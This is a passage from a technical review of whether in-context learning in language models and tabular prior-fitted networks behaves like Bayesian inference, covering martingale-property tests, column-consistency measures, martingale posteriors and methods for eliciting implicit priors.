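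*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the martingale property fails, the forecast for a patient depends on whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last, although the order is arbitrary.

Even a network with a known pretraining prior can fail this test. Suppose a PFN has trained on coins whose biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After one head, it correctly forecasts another head with probability 2/3. After two heads, it still forecasts 2/3 because it cannot count identical rows, although the exact answer is 3/4. After a head and a tail, it forecasts 1/2. If the second toss is sampled from the network's own forecast, its average forecast for the third is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23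 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.61$ instead of 0.67. No prior over coins would produce these forecasts, so the network has no implicit prior even though it has a pretraining prior.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They counted a result as a violation if it fell outside the range that samples from a reference Bayesian model produced:

| Data | Examples in the prompt | Sampled observations | Result |
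|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range, GPT-4 outside it for two of three biases |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | Violations more frequent |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Sentences about patients' symptoms and disease | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long coin sequences are the weakest evidence for this, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, it has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues raise this problem and rely mainly on shorter sequences. The choice of reference prior matters little. In one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured a single side moved the limits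 of the range by only about 0.0001.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the uncertainty about a coin's bias shrinks as examples are added. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral, the two that had done best on the martingale test with coins, came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not describe current ones.

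A later paper, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to a single question, which avoids assuming that the data are exchangeable. If the property holds, the model's answer probabilities converge, and the distribution of their limit measures the model's uncertainty.

Müller and colleagues ran a small test of the martingale property on a PFN in their 2025 position paper. Over 100 datasets from the network's own prior, the average standard deviation of its forecasts shrank slightly in the first few sampled steps and then levelled off. They count the early shrinkage as a violation, but it may not be one. The martingale property requires the averaged forecast to stay the same, but it allows the average width of the individual forecasts to change. If all biases of a coin are equally likely, the exact forecast has a standard deviation of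 0.50 before the first toss and 0.47 after it, whichever side comes up. If the experiment averaged the widths of individual forecasts, exact inference would show some shrinkage too.

### Coherence between columns

Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested whether predictions for different columns of the same row fit together. One of their datasets lists wines with their colour and quality rating. A user can predict the rating without the colour column. Alternatively, the user can predict the colour, predict the rating once for red and once for white, and average the two predictions using the predicted colour probabilities. In symbols, with $a$ for the rating, $b$ for the colour and $x$ for the other features, the two routes agree if

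$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \sum_b \hat p(a \mid b, x)\,\hat p(b \mid x)$$

The paper names this condition marginalization consistency. A stricter condition, factorization consistency, requires the joint prediction for both columns to be the same whichever column comes first:

$$\hat p(a \mid b,x)\,\hat p(b \mid x) = \hat p(b \mid a,x)\,\hat p(a \mid x)$$

They measured violations by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ranges from 0 to 1. They tested six models on ten classification datasets. Four of the six predict full distributions for numerical labels, and they also tested those four on seven regression datasets. Every model violated both conditions on every dataset it was tested on.

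TabPFN-3's average marginalization gap ranged from 0.006 to 0.051 on the classification datasets and from 0.016 to 0.103 on the regression datasets. Factorization gaps were larger. In regression, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.22 for TabPFN v2 and reached 0.48 for TabICLv2 on one dataset. Gaps on individual rows could be much larger than the average. On the wine data, TabPFN-3's marginalization gap averaged 0.02 but reached 0.66 on one row.

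Klötergens and colleagues prove that the two predictions compared have a combined excess log loss of at least the square of the gap. A gap of 0.02 therefore implies at least 0.0004 nats of excess loss, and a gap of 0.66 implies at least 0.44. A typical gap is little guide to accuracy, but the worst rows contain serious errors. The gaps also matter when sampling several columns in turn, as Vetter and colleagues do with simulator parameters, because the result depends on the order of the columns.

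Exact Bayesian inference can also fail the test, so these violations do not show that the models lack a prior. Suppose columns A and B record tosses of the same coin, all biases are equally likely, and the context is a single row with heads in both columns. Without column B, the forecast of heads in A is 2/3. With column B, it is 4/5 if the new toss in B is heads and 3/5 if it is tails, and the weighted average is 0.73. The two forecasts differ by 0.07 because the second also uses the earlier toss in column B as evidence.

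The paper's conditions are, by its own account, stricter than the usual law of total probability, which holds the context fixed. A tabular model cannot be tested with the context fixed, because it cannot use a context column that is missing from the query. In the coin example, the gap falls to 0.001 with 100 context rows and 60 heads in each column. Large gaps on long tables therefore need another explanation, such as approximation error or a prior under which inference needs many rows to learn.

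Pretraining on real tables did not remove the inconsistency. TabDPT was among the less consistent models on factorization, even though it learns to predict random columns from the others, which might be expected to make the two orders agree. However, it had the smallest marginalization gaps on six of the seven regression datasets. It was no more consistent on tables from its own training collection than on others. Across models, the more accurate ones were not reliably more consistent.

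The conditions differ in what a failure rules out:

| Condition | What must stay the same | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | The probability of a sequence in any order | A prior over tasks with independent observations |
| Martingale property | The average forecast after adding the model's own samples | Exchangeability, and therefore such a prior |
| Marginalization consistency | A prediction made directly or through a second column | That the model has learned the true distribution |
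| Factorization consistency | The joint prediction for two columns in either order | That the model has learned the true distribution |

Factorization consistency implies marginalization consistency, but neither column test shows whether the martingale property holds. Klötergens and colleagues say that their results do not refute it.

### Useful uncertainty without coherence

A method named TabMGP shows that a model can violate the martingale property and still give useful estimates of uncertainty. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN to estimate the uncertainty of a quantity such as a regression coefficient, which TabPFN does not report. The procedure is:

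1. Start with the observed table, and draw the features of a new row from the existing rows.
2. Sample the new row's label from TabPFN's prediction, and add the row to the table.
3. Repeat these steps, usually 500 times, and fit the regression to the enlarged table.
4. Repeat the whole process many times, and use the spread of the fitted coefficients as the posterior.

This construction is called a martingale posterior. When the forecasts come from exact Bayesian inference, it recovers the ordinary posterior. The martingale property guarantees that the enlarged tables converge, but Ng and colleagues stress that they can converge without it. They report signs that TabPFN violates both the martingale property and a weaker condition that would also guarantee convergence. Nagler and Rügamer, who found in 2025 that TabPFN does not satisfy the martingale property, used its forecast only for the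 first step and then switched to a rule that satisfies the property exactly. Ng and colleagues instead use TabPFN at every step and check whether the fitted coefficients stabilise.

The tests used 30 data-generating setups with 100 samples each. On the nine real regression datasets, the method's 95% regions contained the best-fitting coefficients in 90% to 100% of samples. Coverage was also good on most real classification datasets but was only 78% to 91% on the synthetic ones.

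TabMGP often did better than the conventional Bayesian posterior in the main comparison, but that baseline was weak. Its prior was centred on an estimate from the same data later used to update it. Using the data twice roughly halves the variance, so the baseline's credible regions are likely to be too small.

The method can achieve good coverage without recovering TabPFN's prior. Without the martingale property, the average of the simulated posterior can differ from the model's direct forecast, as in the example of the network that cannot count. The coverage results show only that the simulated posterior works well for these coefficients. Melnychuk and colleagues also obtained TabPFN's posteriors for treatment effects by adding sampled rows, and these posteriors were biased on the smaller tables.

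### Measuring an implicit prior from outside

A model's forecasts from very little data are the most direct evidence of its prior, but very different priors can produce the same forecasts. For a coherent predictor of coin tosses, the forecast with an empty context is the average bias under the prior, and the forecasts after one or two tosses partly show how the biases vary. Suppose one prior makes every bias equally likely, and another contains only two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.21 and 0.79. Under both, the forecast for heads is 1/2 on the first toss, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. After ten heads, it is 0.92 under the first prior and 0.79 under the second.

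Small contexts therefore reveal little about the support of the prior, which determines what happens on unfamiliar data. The network may also not have been trained on contexts that small. The first TabPFN's pretraining contexts, for example, always had at least one row, so its training did not constrain its predictions from an empty context.

*AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to extract a language model's prior over the parameters of a chosen type of model, such as linear regression. The language model predicts labels for a set of inputs, the researcher fits a regression to these predictions, and repeating this gives a distribution over the coefficients. The researcher can then compare the distributions with and without labelled examples in the prompt to test whether the change follows Bayes' theorem. The researcher must guess the right type of model. If the language model's predictions do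 not follow a linear rule, the coefficients of a linear regression describe them badly.

Another way to estimate a model's prior comes from psychology. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 some data, recorded its estimate, generated new data as if that estimate were true, and repeated the process. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. For men's lifespans, for example, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death, then drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction.

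If each estimate is a sample from the exact posterior, the distribution of estimates converges to the prior. This is because when a hypothesis drawn from the prior generates data, a new hypothesis sampled from the posterior given those data also follows the prior. The method therefore assumes that in-context learning is Bayesian, which Falck and colleagues challenge.

In the coin-toss experiment, GPT-4 saw ten tosses per round, and after 12 rounds most of its estimates were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that favours extreme biases, similar to the one found in people. But a model that repeated the observed proportion of heads would produce the same pattern, because some round eventually contains only heads or only tails by chance, and the chain then stays at 1 or 0. For such a model, the average value of $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the estimate, falls by a tenth each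 round, to 28% of its starting value after 12 rounds.

As a stronger check, Zhu and Griffiths used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein causes or prevents gene expression. For causes, the recovered prior's typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior. For preventive effects, its error was slightly larger than the uniform prior's (0.27 compared with 0.26), but its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers. Overall, the recovered prior predicted the answers only slightly better than a uniform one.

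Researchers can also measure how much a prior helps without finding out what it contains. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), van Leeuwen and van Erp asked how informative a correctly specified parametric model's prior must be for the model to predict as well as a PFN with fewer than 500 rows. PFNs were competitive even with models that had strong, well-calibrated priors. For illustration, in a regression with one feature of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the coefficient carries about as much information as 100 rows. Such a comparison measures the strength of the implicit prior only on the tasks tested, and the result could be very different on others.

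A researcher can also infer gaps in a prior from a model's poor results. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that linear processes in which many features matter are too rare in TabPFN's prior, since the model did badly on them. That is plausible, but approximation error could also explain the poor results. With an open generator, a researcher could count how often it produces such tables.

### Whether language models approximate a posterior

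Xie, Liang and colleagues began the Bayesian account of language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They argue that a model trained to continue documents must infer what each document is about, since a hidden concept such as the topic shapes the whole text. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers the concept they share. On a small artificial dataset with this structure, both transformers and an older type of network learned from examples in the prompt.

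In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues extend this argument. They argue that if the hidden variable is a writer with a particular intention, a language model can combine everything it has seen to predict a new text, and is more than the "stochastic parrot" of a well-known critique. Their evidence comes from small transformers with known priors, not language models. The exact posterior predicted surprising generalisations in these transformers, such as the sloped sine, but the models also departed from the posterior in some cases, such as when they changed to nearest-neighbour predictions on unlikely data.

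Order effects alone do not refute the Bayesian account. Falck and colleagues found violations that rule out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, but documents are not exchangeable. If lists of numbers on the web are often sorted, an exact Bayesian predictor of documents should treat the order of a list as evidence. Xie and colleagues observed sensitivity to the order of examples even in their artificial setting.

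However, this defence can make the account empty. Any model that generates text one step at a time defines a probability distribution over sequences, so it is trivially Bayesian under a prior that contains only that distribution. The claim is informative only if we can name the hidden variables and predict how the model will respond to new data. Müller and colleagues can do that for sines and lines, but nobody can yet do it for web text.

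*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) makes the weaker, more defensible claim that current language models are not exact Bayesian predictors but can have a total log loss close to that of one. If a model's log loss exceeds that of a Bayesian reference by an average of 0.01 nats per example, the total excess over 100 examples is 1 nat, even if reordering the prompt changes every forecast. But such a result holds only for the data tested, because a language model, like a PFN, can be close to a Bayesian reference on familiar examples and far from it on unfamiliar ones.

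### Which findings on PFNs carry over

Whether a finding on PFNs applies to other models depends on what it assumes:

| Finding or method | What it needs | Models with an unknown prior |
|---|---|---|
| Training barely constrains predictions on rare data | Training on log loss | Carries over, but nobody knows which data are rare |
| More rows reduce variance but not necessarily bias | A fixed network with standard attention | Carries over to tabular models with such attention |
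| Exact inference converges to the KL-closest task | Coherent predictions | Carries over only as far as the model is coherent |
| Separating prior error from approximation error | A computable exact posterior | Does not carry over |
| Measuring the distance from simulated data | The generator | Does not carry over |
| Comparing held-out log loss with a baseline | Labelled rows | Carries over |

The argument about rare data applies most clearly to TabPFN models with unpublished generators and to TabDPT. For language models, it applies to the initial training on documents. But instruction tuning then changes the weights for other goals, so even a perfectly trained model may not match the posterior for its documents.

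Some weaknesses of PFNs come from their architecture rather than their prior. The original PFNs cannot count identical rows because they do not number the positions in their input. Language models do number them, so they do not have this obstacle, but the numbering makes their predictions depend on the order of the examples. Ng and colleagues give this order dependence as one reason for building TabMGP on TabPFN rather than on a language model.

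Leakage can distort the held-out comparison for a language model or TabDPT, so a user should test on private records or on data collected after the model's training ended.
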